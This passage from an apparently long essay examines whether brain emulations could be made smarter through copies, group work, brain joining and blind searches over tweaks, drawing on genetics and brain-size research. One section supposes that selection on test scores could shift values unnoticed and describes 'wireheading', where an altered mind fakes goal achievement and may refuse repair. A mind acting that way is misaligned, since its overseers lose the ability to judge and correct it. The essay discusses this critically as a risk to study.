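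The effect is easy to calculate if the quality of each copy's result follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 1,000 independent results lies about 3.2 SDs above the mean. Now suppose that the results of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Each result then has a part that all the copies share and a part of its own, and only the second part gives the group another throw of the dice. The average advantage of the best result shrinks to

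√(1 − ρ) × 3.2 SDs.

With a correlation of 0.9 between copies' results, the best of a thousand copies has an advantage of about 1.0 SD. Adding more copies helps very little. The best of a million independent results lies about 4.9 SDs above the mean, but with the same correlation the advantage is only 1.5 SDs, so a thousand times as much hardware adds only half an SD. Nobody knows the real correlation for emulations, and it would presumably be lower on problems where luck plays a large part.

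Choosing the right person to copy can make up for much of this. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 people and finds the one whose stable, shared part is highest. At a correlation of 0.9, this person is about 3.1 SDs above the average before any copying, and the best of 1,000 copies adds another 1.0. The total is 4.1, compared with the 3.2 that the employer could expect from the best of 1,000 different people trying once each. But this assumes that the test is perfect and that the same person is best suited to every problem. If the chosen person has no chance of solving a particular problem, someone who did worse on the test might still solve it.

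The employer could also make the copies less alike by giving them different teachers, reading and problems. Ten years of separate careers would produce real differences in what they know, but might do less to change how quickly they learn or what kinds of argument they find natural.

The best-known model of why differences help comes from the social scientist Scott Page. *Collective Wisdom* (2011), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, explains that Page treats problem solving as a search for the highest point in a landscape of possible solutions, where each searcher can see only part of the landscape. A group of unexceptional searchers who see it very differently will typically beat a group of experts who see it in much the same way. When one searcher gets stuck on a low hill, another with a different view may find a way up, but ten copies of the best searcher would all get stuck on the same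 hill.

The formal version of this result, which Page published with Lu Hong in 2004, fits emulations unusually well. Its proof draws searchers from a pool so large that the ablest are all of the same type, so it compares a varied group with copies of the best one. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. One assumption, which may fail on the hardest scientific problems, is that whenever a searcher gets stuck short of the best solution, some other type of searcher can make progress.

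Another difficulty, raised in *Collective Wisdom*, is that Page assumes groups can easily combine their members' perspectives. In real groups, people often misunderstand or ignore one another. Copies would probably combine their ideas more easily, but they would have fewer different ideas to combine. Hanson expects successful teams of emulations to mix information sources and styles of thinking, which would mean drawing members from several clans.

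### What groups of people show

Nobody can test groups of copies yet, but psychologists have looked for something like general intelligence in groups of people. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources, and then played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, called *c*, explained 43 percent of the variation in scores. A group's result at draughts had a correlation of 0.52 with its *c* and 0.18 with its members' average intelligence, and the second correlation was too small to distinguish from zero with so few groups.

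The second study used 152 groups and ended with an architectural design task. When 63 people did this task alone, their intelligence predicted their results (a correlation of 0.33). When groups did the task, the members' average intelligence again made no significant difference to the results. Groups tended to have a higher *c* if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and a lower *c* if a few members did most of the talking.

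These findings would be encouraging for emulations, because organising a group better is easier than improving a brain, but other researchers have disputed them. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2016), Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and concluded that individual IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson reanalysed six earlier samples in 2017 and found no support for a general factor that explains much of how groups perform.

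*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled the available results. Across eight samples with 857 groups, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task. In the five samples that also measured individual intelligence, members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance, although earlier reviews of a much wider range of groups had put it at 0.28. About 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. More worryingly, Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor every time they tried, but no independent attempt had fully succeeded. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported strong support for the factor from 22 studies with 5,279 people, but Woolley was a co-author, so the paper did not settle the matter.

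The way a group works together probably affects its results, but these studies don't show that its members' ability is unimportant. Averages over three people also vary less than individual scores, which makes any effect of ability harder to see. And the studies compare groups with other groups, so even if *c* is real, a high score doesn't show that a group can solve problems its best member could not have solved alone. Emulations would allow a much better experiment. Researchers could build every group from copies of the same person, organise the groups differently, and compare them with a single copy given the same total subjective time.

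Studies of research teams come closer to the work in question. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It counted a paper as disruptive when later papers cited it without also citing the earlier work it had built on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, and large ones to develop existing ideas. Team size may not be the cause, because large teams often form around problems that need expensive equipment and have a fairly clear goal. Still, someone with 1,000 copies might do well to divide many of them into teams of two or three and let those teams disagree.

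### Joining two brains

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) discusses a more radical way to combine minds, by building artificial connections between brains. A few connections might only improve communication, but enough of them might turn two minds into one. Sotala and Valpola compare this to a split-brain operation in reverse.

In a split-brain operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, if only the half without speech sees an object, the patient may be unable to name it but can still pick it out with the hand that half controls. When the bundle is intact, the two halves share so much information that hardly anyone would describe a healthy person as a team of two.

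Sotala and Valpola propose an "exocortex" for biological brains, an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. Two people could connect their exocortices, and the connections might become richer as both brains learned to use them. Engineers could add such connections to emulations in software, without surgery. Hanson describes a simpler form of contact, in which one emulation reads the surface of another's mind by putting areas of its own brain into the same state as the matching areas of the other's.

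A joined pair might be qualitatively smarter because it could consider more at once. Two colleagues who each understand half of a problem have to put their thoughts into words, and each can keep only a few of the other's points in mind. If neither can hold the whole problem, talking may never lead them to a solution that depends on seeing all of it together. A joined mind might have both halves available in a single train of thought. Researchers could test this as they would test an altered copy, by comparing a joined pair with two separate copies who were free to talk. If the joined pair did better, it would be reasonable to call it one better mind.

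Joining brains might not produce a smarter mind. Human attention seems to be narrow even though the brain has billions of cells working in parallel, so two joined brains might have twice the memories but no more capacity for thought. Their signals might also interfere with each other. Copies would be the easiest to join because their wiring matches, but copies made only a week ago would have almost nothing new to tell each other. A physicist and a biologist would have much more to exchange, but each brain has formed its own patterns for what it knows, so engineers would have to find a translation between them or let the brains learn one.

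If joining worked between copies that had spent years apart, it would answer Hanson's objection that their skills cannot be merged. Sotala also considers sharing skills without joining the minds, so that one mind could master a subject and pass the skill to all the others. This would work only if skills can be separated from the rest of a mind and engineers know where to find them. Engineers might not know this in Hanson's scenario, where brains remain poorly understood.

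### What the group can do that its best member cannot

If the copies do not merge, the best of them could do much of the group's work alone, given more time. But the group would keep some advantages even if that member had no deadline. A mind that has failed at a problem hundreds of times does not approach it freshly on the next attempt, whereas a new copy can. A single mind also ages, and it may not be able to stay expert in forty fields at once. Forty copies could specialise, and together they could design a machine that none of them fully understood. People already work this way. The proof that classifies all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and very few people have ever understood all of it.

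But the mathematicians could divide that proof into pieces, and somebody had to understand each piece. Separate copies could not do this with a discovery that depends on one idea too large for any of them to hold in mind.

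## How could an emulation be changed so that it thinks better?

Someone would have to alter the mind itself to let it hold larger ideas, and emulation offers no obvious way to do that.

### Why a better copy is not a better mind

Chalmers calls a method of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it and the improved method yields more intelligent minds. Machine learning is probably extendible, because a team that had trained a program to human level could improve the learning algorithm or train the program for longer. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

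He puts emulation in the same class as reproduction. Early emulations will contain errors and will probably think worse than their originals. In 1994, Hanson expected models that got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. Correcting such errors makes an emulation more capable until it performs as well as its original. After that, more accurate scans and cell models only reproduce the same abilities and failings more exactly. To go further, engineers have to make the model differ from the brain on purpose, and they can be good at copying brains without knowing which differences would help.

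Chalmers concludes that emulation needs another method to supplement it. Emulations on faster hardware or in large clusters might develop a more intelligent machine sooner than people could. Researchers might use emulated brains to learn how thinking works and then build something new, or they might modify the emulations directly.

Chalmers also considers an objection to all of these methods, which is that humans might be at a "local maximum", like one of Page's searchers stuck on a low hill. Better minds would then be possible, but there would be no easy path to them from minds like ours. He sees little reason to believe this about minds in general, though he doesn't rule it out. This worry is more serious for emulations than for other kinds of AI, because an emulation starts with exactly the human design.

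### What engineers might change

Drugs are the easiest thing to imitate. Many drugs change how strongly certain cells respond to certain chemical signals, and in an emulation those responses are numbers in a program that engineers can change. Shulman suggests altering emulations to mimic drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion thread, adds changes that no doctor could make, such as firing any neuron at will or setting the number of receptors on each cell in patterns that never occur in nature.

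Engineers could imitate a drug without knowing why it helps, but they would have to know which numbers in the emulation to change, and their model would have to include the relevant chemistry, which most current models leave out. Living brains also adapt to many drugs, for example by reducing the number of receptors, and a faithful emulation would do the same. To make the benefit last, engineers would have to find that adaptation and switch it off, even though it may be protecting the brain from harm.

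Genetic changes would be hard to imitate in an emulated adult because many of the genes that shape a brain act while it is growing. Hanson expected early emulation technology to be unable to create a baby's brain from scratch or model a child's development correctly. Until that changes, engineers could imitate only what a gene does in adult cells.

Removing fatigue is a more ambitious change. Restarting a rested copy removes tiredness but also erases recent memories. Sotala also considers editing the brain's state to remove the neural effects of tiredness and boredom, so that the emulation can continue with its memories intact. This requires knowing which changes in a tired brain are harmful and which are useful. A day's work leaves traces that sleep may need in order to store what the person learned, and an edit that erased those traces would make the emulation alert but leave it less able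 to remember what it had learned.

Boredom is also useful, because a mathematician who never tired of an approach might spend thirty years on one that a bored colleague would have dropped after three. Even a perfect edit would only keep an emulation at its best all day. It would solve more problems in a given time, but not necessarily any that the original person couldn't have solved at their best.

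Extra neurons or connections might do more for the quality of thought, for instance by letting an emulation keep more in mind at once. According to the discussion thread, there is no precedent for adding tissue to a human brain. A surgeon would have to run long nerve fibres through a dense tangle of existing ones, supply the new tissue with blood and prevent the body from rejecting it. An engineer working on an emulation would only have to add entries to a list of connections.

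Choosing the entries is the difficult part. New cells connected at random would add noise. Engineers would need to know which circuits limit the ability they want to improve, and how those circuits learn. If they knew the learning rules well enough, they might connect the new cells roughly and let experience refine the connections. The emulation would then have to keep learning for months or years as a brain does, which is a much harder test of a model than reproducing a few seconds of activity.

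Sotala goes further and proposes new mental modules, parts of the mind that each specialise in one kind of information, as parts of the human brain seem to do for faces and language. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. The visual system picks out what stays the same when the lighting changes, so people see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light.

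Two programs can likewise produce the same series of numbers in different ways, one by adding up from the start and the other by repeatedly calling itself. A programmer has to work out that they are equivalent, but a mind with a codic cortex might see it at once.

To build such a module, engineers would have to specify which features of code matter, write a program that extracts them, and deliver the results in a form that the rest of the brain could use. Nobody knows what form that is. Hanson noted in a 1994 essay that evolution has mostly left the brain's old, complex systems alone and added new functions by wrapping modules around them. Adding a module may therefore disturb an emulation less than rewiring it would. Engineers might also connect ordinary software to the emulation's senses and let the emulation learn to read the output, but the software might then be a separate tool, like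 a calculator, rather than part of its thinking.

The hardest alteration is to redesign the brain's algorithms, the procedures it uses to work things out. The benefits could be very large. Sotala cites a report by advisers to the US president, which found that computers had become 43 million times faster at a standard production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But this kind of improvement would only let an emulation think the same thoughts faster or with less computation. To improve the thoughts themselves, engineers would have to replace, for example, the way the brain weighs evidence or comes up with explanations.

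Anyone trying to improve an emulation's thinking would first have to discover how it thinks now. Sotala says that a mind can sensibly modify itself only if it understands its own architecture, and that gaining this understanding may be harder for an emulation than for an AI designed to be readable. Anyone who understood a brain that well might also be able to build a new mind from scratch. In 1994, Hanson treated that degree of understanding as one of the things that would end the era of emulations.

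### Searching without a theory

Engineers could try many of the simpler alterations and see which ones work. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online survey, classifies emulation as a "figure it out ourselves" method, because someone still has to find out what makes the emulated brain smarter. It adds that this would be easier in a computer, where researchers could inspect every part of the model, repeat a computation exactly, and compare two versions that differ in a single component.

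Shulman describes a possible search in which researchers make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation and treat each copy differently. They test the copies, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free the computers. The treatments could be teaching methods or software changes. He expects most software changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

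A search might test 10,000 variants at once, giving each six months of subjective time for training and tests. At 1,000 times human speed, this would take about 4.4 hours. If the hardware needed is proportional to speed, the search would require as much as ten million emulations running at human speed. Running the variants at human speed would require a thousandth of that hardware but take six months. Either way, the variants would live through a total of 5,000 subjective years.

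Speed matters because each generation has to wait for the one before it. A hundred generations would take 50 years at human speed but 18 days at 1,000 times that speed.

Researchers could use much less computing by testing in stages. If one subjective day were enough to identify the 95 percent of variants that are badly impaired, only 500 would need the full six months. Testing a generation would then take fewer than 280 subjective years instead of 5,000.

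They would also have to choose sensibly what to vary. Changing one random synapse would have no noticeable effect, and changing a billion would probably wreck the brain. The most promising targets are settings that apply to a whole type of cell or a whole region, such as how easily one type of neuron fires. This kind of search doesn't require knowing why a change works, but the people running it still need enough neuroscience to know which settings are worth changing.

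### Lucky winners and clashing changes

The variant with the highest score will usually be worse than it looks. Suppose the real effects of 10,000 alterations on a test score follow a bell curve, with an average loss of 5 points, since most changes do harm, and an SD of 3 points. Chance variation on the day of the test adds an error with an SD of 4 points, so the measured scores have an SD of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The best of 10,000 scores will be about 3.85 SDs, or 19 points, above the average. Since the average is a loss of 5 points, the top variant appears to have gained 14.

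But only 36 percent of the variance in the scores (9/25) comes from real differences between the variants. On average, then, the winner is really about 7 points better than the typical variant, not 19, and only 2 points better than the original. A perfect test would have found a variant more than 6 points better than the original.

Researchers can correct the estimate by testing the best hundred or so variants again on new problems, which often changes the winner. They could also give the same alteration to many copies and average their results. Another danger is that the tests measure the wrong thing. A variant might do well on six months of puzzles because it has become unusually obedient and fond of puzzles, yet have no research ideas of its own.

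Improvements found separately may also fail to combine. One change might improve recall by making certain neurons fire more easily, and another might speed up learning by weakening the cells that inhibit those neurons. Each could help alone, but together they might cause seizures.

Researchers couldn't test every combination of tweaks. Hanson imagines a time when emulations have 1,000 useful tweaks available. These form about 500,000 pairs, which would take nine days to test at the rate in the example. They also form 166 million groups of three, which would take more than eight years, and larger combinations would take too long to be practical.

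A search by generations avoids much of this difficulty because it tests each new change in a brain that already has the earlier ones. But the order of the changes then matters. A change accepted early may rule out a better one later, and the search can get stuck at a combination that no small change improves, even though better combinations exist.

### How far could tweaks go?

Hanson allows only a limited set of tweaks because he assumes that brains will remain too complex to understand. *Book review*, a review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor, interprets him as allowing moderate improvements that come fairly quickly and at most double IQ before returns diminish. IQ scores can't really be doubled, since they only rank people, but on this reading even Hanson's limited tweaks could make an emulation smarter than any living person. The reviewer finds Hanson's reasons for expecting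 these improvements to have little effect on the emulation economy "somewhat plausible" but doubts that many sceptics will accept them.

In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon accepts part of Hanson's premise. She compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a change in one place has unexpected effects elsewhere. She answers that "if evolution can try variations, so can we", and that a version that works can be copied at once to every available computer. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding. Engineers could select far more strictly than evolution did, and for thinking alone.

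The comparison makes the engineers' task look easier than it is in one respect. When evolution varied genes, each animal's parts adjusted to one another as it developed, but emulation engineers would be changing an adult brain whose parts had already adjusted to the old settings.

*Critical take on The Age of Em*, a 2016 exchange on the Extropians' mailing list, records a disagreement about the same comparison with software. One participant called the brain "spaghetti object code". Object code is the form of a program that a machine runs, without the names and comments that help people read it. Another replied that brains are modular, which object code is not obviously, and that whole sciences are devoted to describing them. Those sciences will have advanced a great deal by the time emulations exist. This is a good reason not to assume that engineers will know as little as they do now. But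 Hanson's assumption requires only that they not know how billions of cells together produce a good idea, and they could understand cells well long before they understand that.

Brains can also keep working after major damage. Some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove half of the cerebrum. This tolerance makes experiments on emulations more practical, because more of the altered versions will work well enough to test. It isn't evidence that any of them will think better, and a brain that compensates well for damage may also counteract attempted improvements.

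The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has, such as how much the average alteration lowers an emulation's score. In the earlier example, it lowered the score by 5 points, and the best of 10,000 variants was better than the original. If it lowered the score by 15 points and the spread were the same, even a perfect test would probably find no variant as good as the original.

Engineers could make smaller changes to an emulation. Unless a setting is already at a local maximum, adjusting it slightly in one direction or the other should help. But small gains are hard to detect, because an effect one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as much testing. Blind search should therefore achieve something if human brains are not already at such a maximum and researchers have enough computers.

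In the first years, there might not be enough computing power for the search described above. If a machine could at first run just one emulation at human speed, and the performance of such machines doubled every two years, it would take about 27 years before a single machine could run the search at human speed, and more than 46 years before one could run it 1,000 times faster. A government might buy many machines, and better software would help, but "early" in this debate should probably mean decades after the first emulation, unless computers are already plentiful when it arrives.

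Experiments on smaller brains could begin sooner. The Book review suggests that, with only small changes to Hanson's assumptions, tweaking the intelligence of emulated bonobos might produce superhuman minds. Animal trials would at least show how often alterations help and whether an alteration that helps one brain also helps another. Shulman expects some improvements to work only in the individual in whom researchers found them, and others to work in unrelated emulations too.

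Finally, a successful search would not necessarily lead to an explosion of intelligence. The improved copies could take over the search, and if they were better at it, the next improvement might be larger or come sooner. But Chalmers acknowledges that returns might diminish, with a gain of 10 percent leading to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 percent. He also notes that more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers. An alteration that made an emulation much better at geometry might not help it do the neuroscience needed for the next improvement.

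### What tests may miss

Changes that make an emulation think better might also change what it wants. The circuits for motivation and reasoning are closely connected, and a search that selects for test scores will accept a change in motives if it doesn't lower the scores. Salamon warns that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman fast". Even if each accepted change had only a 2 percent chance of shifting some important value without anyone noticing, the chance that all the values survived 100 changes would be about 13 percent.

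Sotala mentions two precautions a mind might take before changing itself. It might formally prove that the change preserves its goals, or it might test modified copies intensively. A proof needs an exact statement of the goals, and a human brain doesn't contain one that anyone could look up. Tests are more realistic, but they work best on minds that resemble those the testers already know.

Researchers could also leave long gaps between generations, so that the improved copies have time to study how the last change affected them. Shulman thinks competition would favor less caution. If an alteration raised productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values, groups that refused it might be unable to pay for their hardware, leaving only those that had adopted it.

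A test lasting six subjective months would miss damage that takes years to appear, such as dementia that develops after thirty years. The high speed of emulations makes this problem easier to handle than it is in medicine. Researchers could run the 100 best variants for 50 subjective years in 18 days, using as much computing as the original round of 10,000. But they would have to do this before using a variant as a template, which would slow the search from several generations a day to one every few weeks.

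Self-deception is a risk when emulations alter themselves. Sotala describes "wireheading", in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. In his example, an emulation distressed by the deaths of its friends gives itself the delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it may no longer want to be repaired. An emulated scientist might do something similar by accident. If an alteration made the feeling of understanding stronger or more frequent, it would seem to the emulation like a great improvement, even if its actual understanding were no better. Other people would therefore have to judge the altered emulation's work, preferably on problems with answers they can check, and keep an unaltered copy that could decide whether to reverse the change.

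### The minds that fail

If 95 percent of the variants in each generation were impaired, a hundred generations of 10,000 variants would produce 950,000 impaired minds. Some might be confused, terrified or in pain. Whether emulations can feel anything is an open question, but anyone who ran this search would risk causing suffering on that scale.

Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Sandberg as saying, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) approaches the problem through animals, whose emulations will probably come first, and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example: if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is present when someone pinches an emulated mouse's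 tail. Applied to people, the principle would rule out most of a blind search, because no ethics committee would let a surgeon make random changes to 10,000 healthy brains.

Someone might volunteer to have their copies altered, as members of Shulman's superorganisms presumably would. But the original would consent before the alteration, and the altered copy may be unable to understand that consent or may want to withdraw it. The volunteers would also be unusual, since most people would mind creating thousands of damaged versions of themselves, and those who don't may not be the most careful about a gradual change in values.

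Researchers could avoid some of the harm. They could stop a variant at the first sign of distress, although they would then learn less about changes that cause trouble at first and help later. They could also store failed copies instead of deleting them. This would not undo what the copies had already suffered, but someone might be able to repair them later. A stored copy uses no computing power, and storage should be cheap if emulations can afford to save themselves as often as Hanson expects.

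### When it stops being that person

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, any difference between an emulation and its original must be smaller than the brain's own noise. A change that reliably improves thinking must have an effect larger than that noise, or no test could detect it. So after the first useful change, the system is technically no longer an emulation. We apply a looser standard to people, since someone who drinks strong coffee has also changed how their neurons respond but is still the same person.

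The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Shulman quotes, distinguished psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as memories and intentions, from psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. After one tweak, an emulation of a mathematician would be strongly connected to her. After a hundred generations of tweaks, each version might be strongly connected to the one before, while the last shared little with her except some childhood memories. The last version would still be continuous with her in Parfit's sense, but it would be odd to call it a copy of her.

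The discussion thread on "shredding" emulation calls minds that have changed this much "neuromorphic". They are still built on the pattern of a brain, but they no longer represent any particular person's. The thread argues that employers would prefer such minds and that emulations with some control over their own design would choose to become them, so there would hardly be a distinct period of human emulations. This argument depends on the claim that emulations are easy to improve, which the thread mostly asserts without showing. If the claim is right, emulation would lead to minds smarter than people, but these would be successors to the copies. If Hanson is right that only limited tweaks are possible, the altered minds would still be recognisable as particular people, with whatever modest improvements their brains could take.

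## Does biology suggest that the human brain can be improved?

The human brain may already be close to the best that its design allows, in which case a search among altered emulations would find little improvement. The evidence comes from comparing people, altering animals and asking what limited the brain's evolution. Much of it concerns how brains grow, which engineers could not easily change in a copy of an adult brain, but it gives some idea of how much improvement is possible.

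### Bigger brains

Sotala points out that larger brains tend to go with higher intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. He takes this as a sign that more parallel computing power could make a digital mind more intelligent as well as faster.

Among humans, the correlation between brain volume and IQ is real but weak. The first study to measure it with brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51. In 2005, the psychologist Michael McDaniel pooled studies covering 1,530 people and got 0.33. Ten years later, Jakob Pietschnig and his co-authors pooled data on about 8,000 people and got 0.24. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues extended this to more than 26,000 people and again found 0.24 among healthy participants. They also repeated the analysis with every reasonable choice of studies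 and methods they could identify, and the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They think even 0.24 is probably too high, because published correlations tended to be larger than unpublished ones.

Pooling many small studies mixes results from different scanners and tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using a single British sample of middle-aged and older volunteers. About 18,000 of them had a brain scan and at least one test score, and the correlation between total brain volume and general intelligence was 0.28.

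A correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ is not much use for judging individuals. If you chose two people at random and guessed that the one with the larger brain had the higher IQ, you would be right about 58 percent of the time.

Suppose, though, that the whole correlation is causal, so that enlarging a brain raises IQ by the amount the correlation predicts. Enlarging an average brain by 2 SDs would then raise IQ by 0.24 × 2 = 0.48 SDs, or about 7 points. In the UK Biobank sample, the average brain volume was about 1,170 cubic centimetres, with an SD of about 110, so gaining those 7 points would require a brain almost a fifth larger.

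### Size, or something that goes with it?

Larger brains might not be the reason for the higher scores. Good nutrition in childhood could raise both. Or intelligent people might tend to marry people with large heads, so their children inherit both traits even though neither causes the other.

Lee and Morris (2025) explain how comparing siblings rules out the second possibility. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so unrelated genes that the parents brought together don't reliably stay together in their children. If the sibling with the larger brain also tends to have the higher IQ, marriage patterns can't be the explanation. Studies with fewer than 100 participants had looked for this pattern without finding it, but Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found it in larger samples.

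A second test uses genetic variants, places in the genome where people's DNA differs. If larger brains make people more intelligent, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence. But a variant could also raise intelligence without enlarging the brain, such as by improving how synapses adjust. Lee and Morris report that all 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume in one study affected IQ in the same direction. Of 243 variants linked to IQ, only 151 (62 percent) affected brain volume in the same direction. We would expect this pattern if brain size were one of many causes of intelligence.

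The pattern became weaker when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in important regions. The genetic overlap between brain volume and intelligence is also small. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, estimated a genetic correlation of 0.24, so only about 6 percent of the genetic variation in one is associated with genetic variation in the other.

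Sex differences are another reason to doubt that volume itself is what matters. Men's brains are about 1.4 SDs larger on average, according to figures that Cox and colleagues cite. If volume alone mattered, the calculation above would give men an advantage of about 5 IQ points, but the actual difference in average intelligence is very small or zero. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

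To use these findings, an engineer would therefore need to know what brain volume is a proxy for. Adding 20% more neurons to an emulation, spread evenly, might raise its IQ by 7 points or not at all.

### Beyond the human range

Doubling the volume of an average brain would put it more than 10 SDs above the mean. If the same linear relationship held that far, this would add about 38 IQ points. But nobody has ever had a brain that large, and there is no reason to expect the relationship to hold.

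The benefit of a larger brain may level off or reverse even within the human range. *Head circumference and intelligence, schooling, employment, and income*, a review of studies of head size, describes a study that tested babies' development at 14 months. Each extra millimetre of head circumference at birth was associated with a score 0.47 points higher among babies in the smallest tenth, but 0.38 points lower among those in the largest tenth. The second figure could easily be chance, since that group had only 128 babies, and an unusually large head at birth can be a sign of illness. Still, the finding doesn't support the idea that a larger brain is always better.

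Other species provide even clearer evidence that a larger brain is not necessarily more intelligent. Elephants do not do science, although their brains weigh about three times as much as people's.

### Thousands of small differences

Genes provide a different kind of evidence about how much better a human brain could be. Twin and adoption studies suggest that genes account for between 50 and 80 percent of the variation in *g* among people in ordinary environments. No single gene accounts for much of it. The largest study of common variants to date, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026), covered 490,700 people and found 620 variants detectably associated with test scores. Each variant typically shifts the score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Many of the participants had never taken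 the test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other facts about them, such as their education. These estimates correlated at only 0.46 with real scores where both existed.

The physicist Stephen Hsu, in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), argued that this pattern leaves enormous room for improvement. He estimated that roughly 10,000 variants affect intelligence, most of them fairly rare and harmful. No one has the good version of all of them, because the chance of inheriting every one is tiny.

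A simplified calculation shows how far above average a person with no harmful variants would be. Suppose there are 10,000 variants with equal effects, and each person has a 10 percent chance of carrying the harmful version of each. The average person then has 1,000 harmful versions. The SD is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so almost everybody has between 900 and 1,100. Someone with none would be 1,000/30, or about 33, genetic SDs above average. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, one genetic SD equals about 0.7 SDs of IQ, so this person's IQ would be more than 23 SDs above average, compared with probably 6 to 7 for the most intelligent person alive.

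IQ scores have no meaning that far from the average, so the figure of 23 is not a prediction. But the argument holds even if the gain is much smaller. On the same assumptions, removing about 270 of the 1,000 harmful versions would make someone as intelligent as the most intelligent person alive, and removing more would make them more intelligent still.

#### Do the effects add up?

Hsu's argument assumes that the effects of different variants add together, but they might interact instead. One variant might help only in people who lack another, or two helpful variants might do the same job, so that having both is no better than having one.

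Comparing twins can test whether genetic effects simply add up or interact, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. Fraternal twins should be at least half as similar as identical twins if the effects add up, and less similar than that if interactions are important. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026) reports that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, fits the additive model well, with additive effects explaining 66 percent of the variation. Results for some other mental abilities suggested interactions.

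This supports Hsu's argument within the normal range. It is much weaker evidence about someone with hundreds fewer harmful variants than anybody alive, because effects that add up near the average can interfere with one another at the extremes.

Animal breeding is the best evidence that traits can go far beyond their original range. Modern broiler chickens weigh more than four times as much as chickens from a 1957 breed at the same age. But they suffer from weak legs and strained hearts. Breeders also had decades to reject birds that did badly, and body weight is a much simpler trait than the ability to think.

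#### How much of the effect is really genetic?

Part of what looks like the effect of a person's genes may come from the family they grew up in. For example, parents with certain variants might read more to their children and also pass those variants on to them. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a "polygenic score", which adds up the effects of many variants in one person, still predicts intelligence among children whose parents have the same scores.

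The score still predicts IQ after this correction, but less well. Lee and Morris cite a study in which the corrected effect was about 80 percent as large. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, made the same correction for 4,968 British children and their parents, and the effect again fell but did not disappear. A separate score, for traits other than intelligence that help people stay in education, had no clear effect on IQ once the researchers accounted for the parents.

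The correction lowers Hsu's estimate but doesn't change his conclusion. Even if every effect were only 80 percent as large as it looked, a person with no harmful variants would still be far outside the human range.

#### What nobody has observed

The more serious difficulty is that there are no people to test the prediction on. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that the relation between polygenic scores and ability was linear up to 3 SDs above the mean, where people were about one to two SDs above average in cognitive and educational outcomes. This is encouraging, but 3 SDs is far short of 33.

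Evidence from rare variants fits the idea that most people's brains carry small defects. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare, damaging changes affected test scores, and the changes lowered scores in every case, typically by between a quarter and a whole SD. It is not very surprising that broken genes do harm, but breaking a gene that held intelligence back should raise scores, and the study found no such gene.

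If Hsu is right, much of the difference between people comes from the number of small genetic faults they carry. An emulation copied from an exceptional person would have fewer, but by his figures it would still have many hundreds. The genetic evidence therefore suggests that better human brains are possible, but correcting the genes would not rebuild a brain that has already grown.

### Animals that learn faster

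Biologists have made animals that learn better than normal ones, sometimes by changing a single gene.

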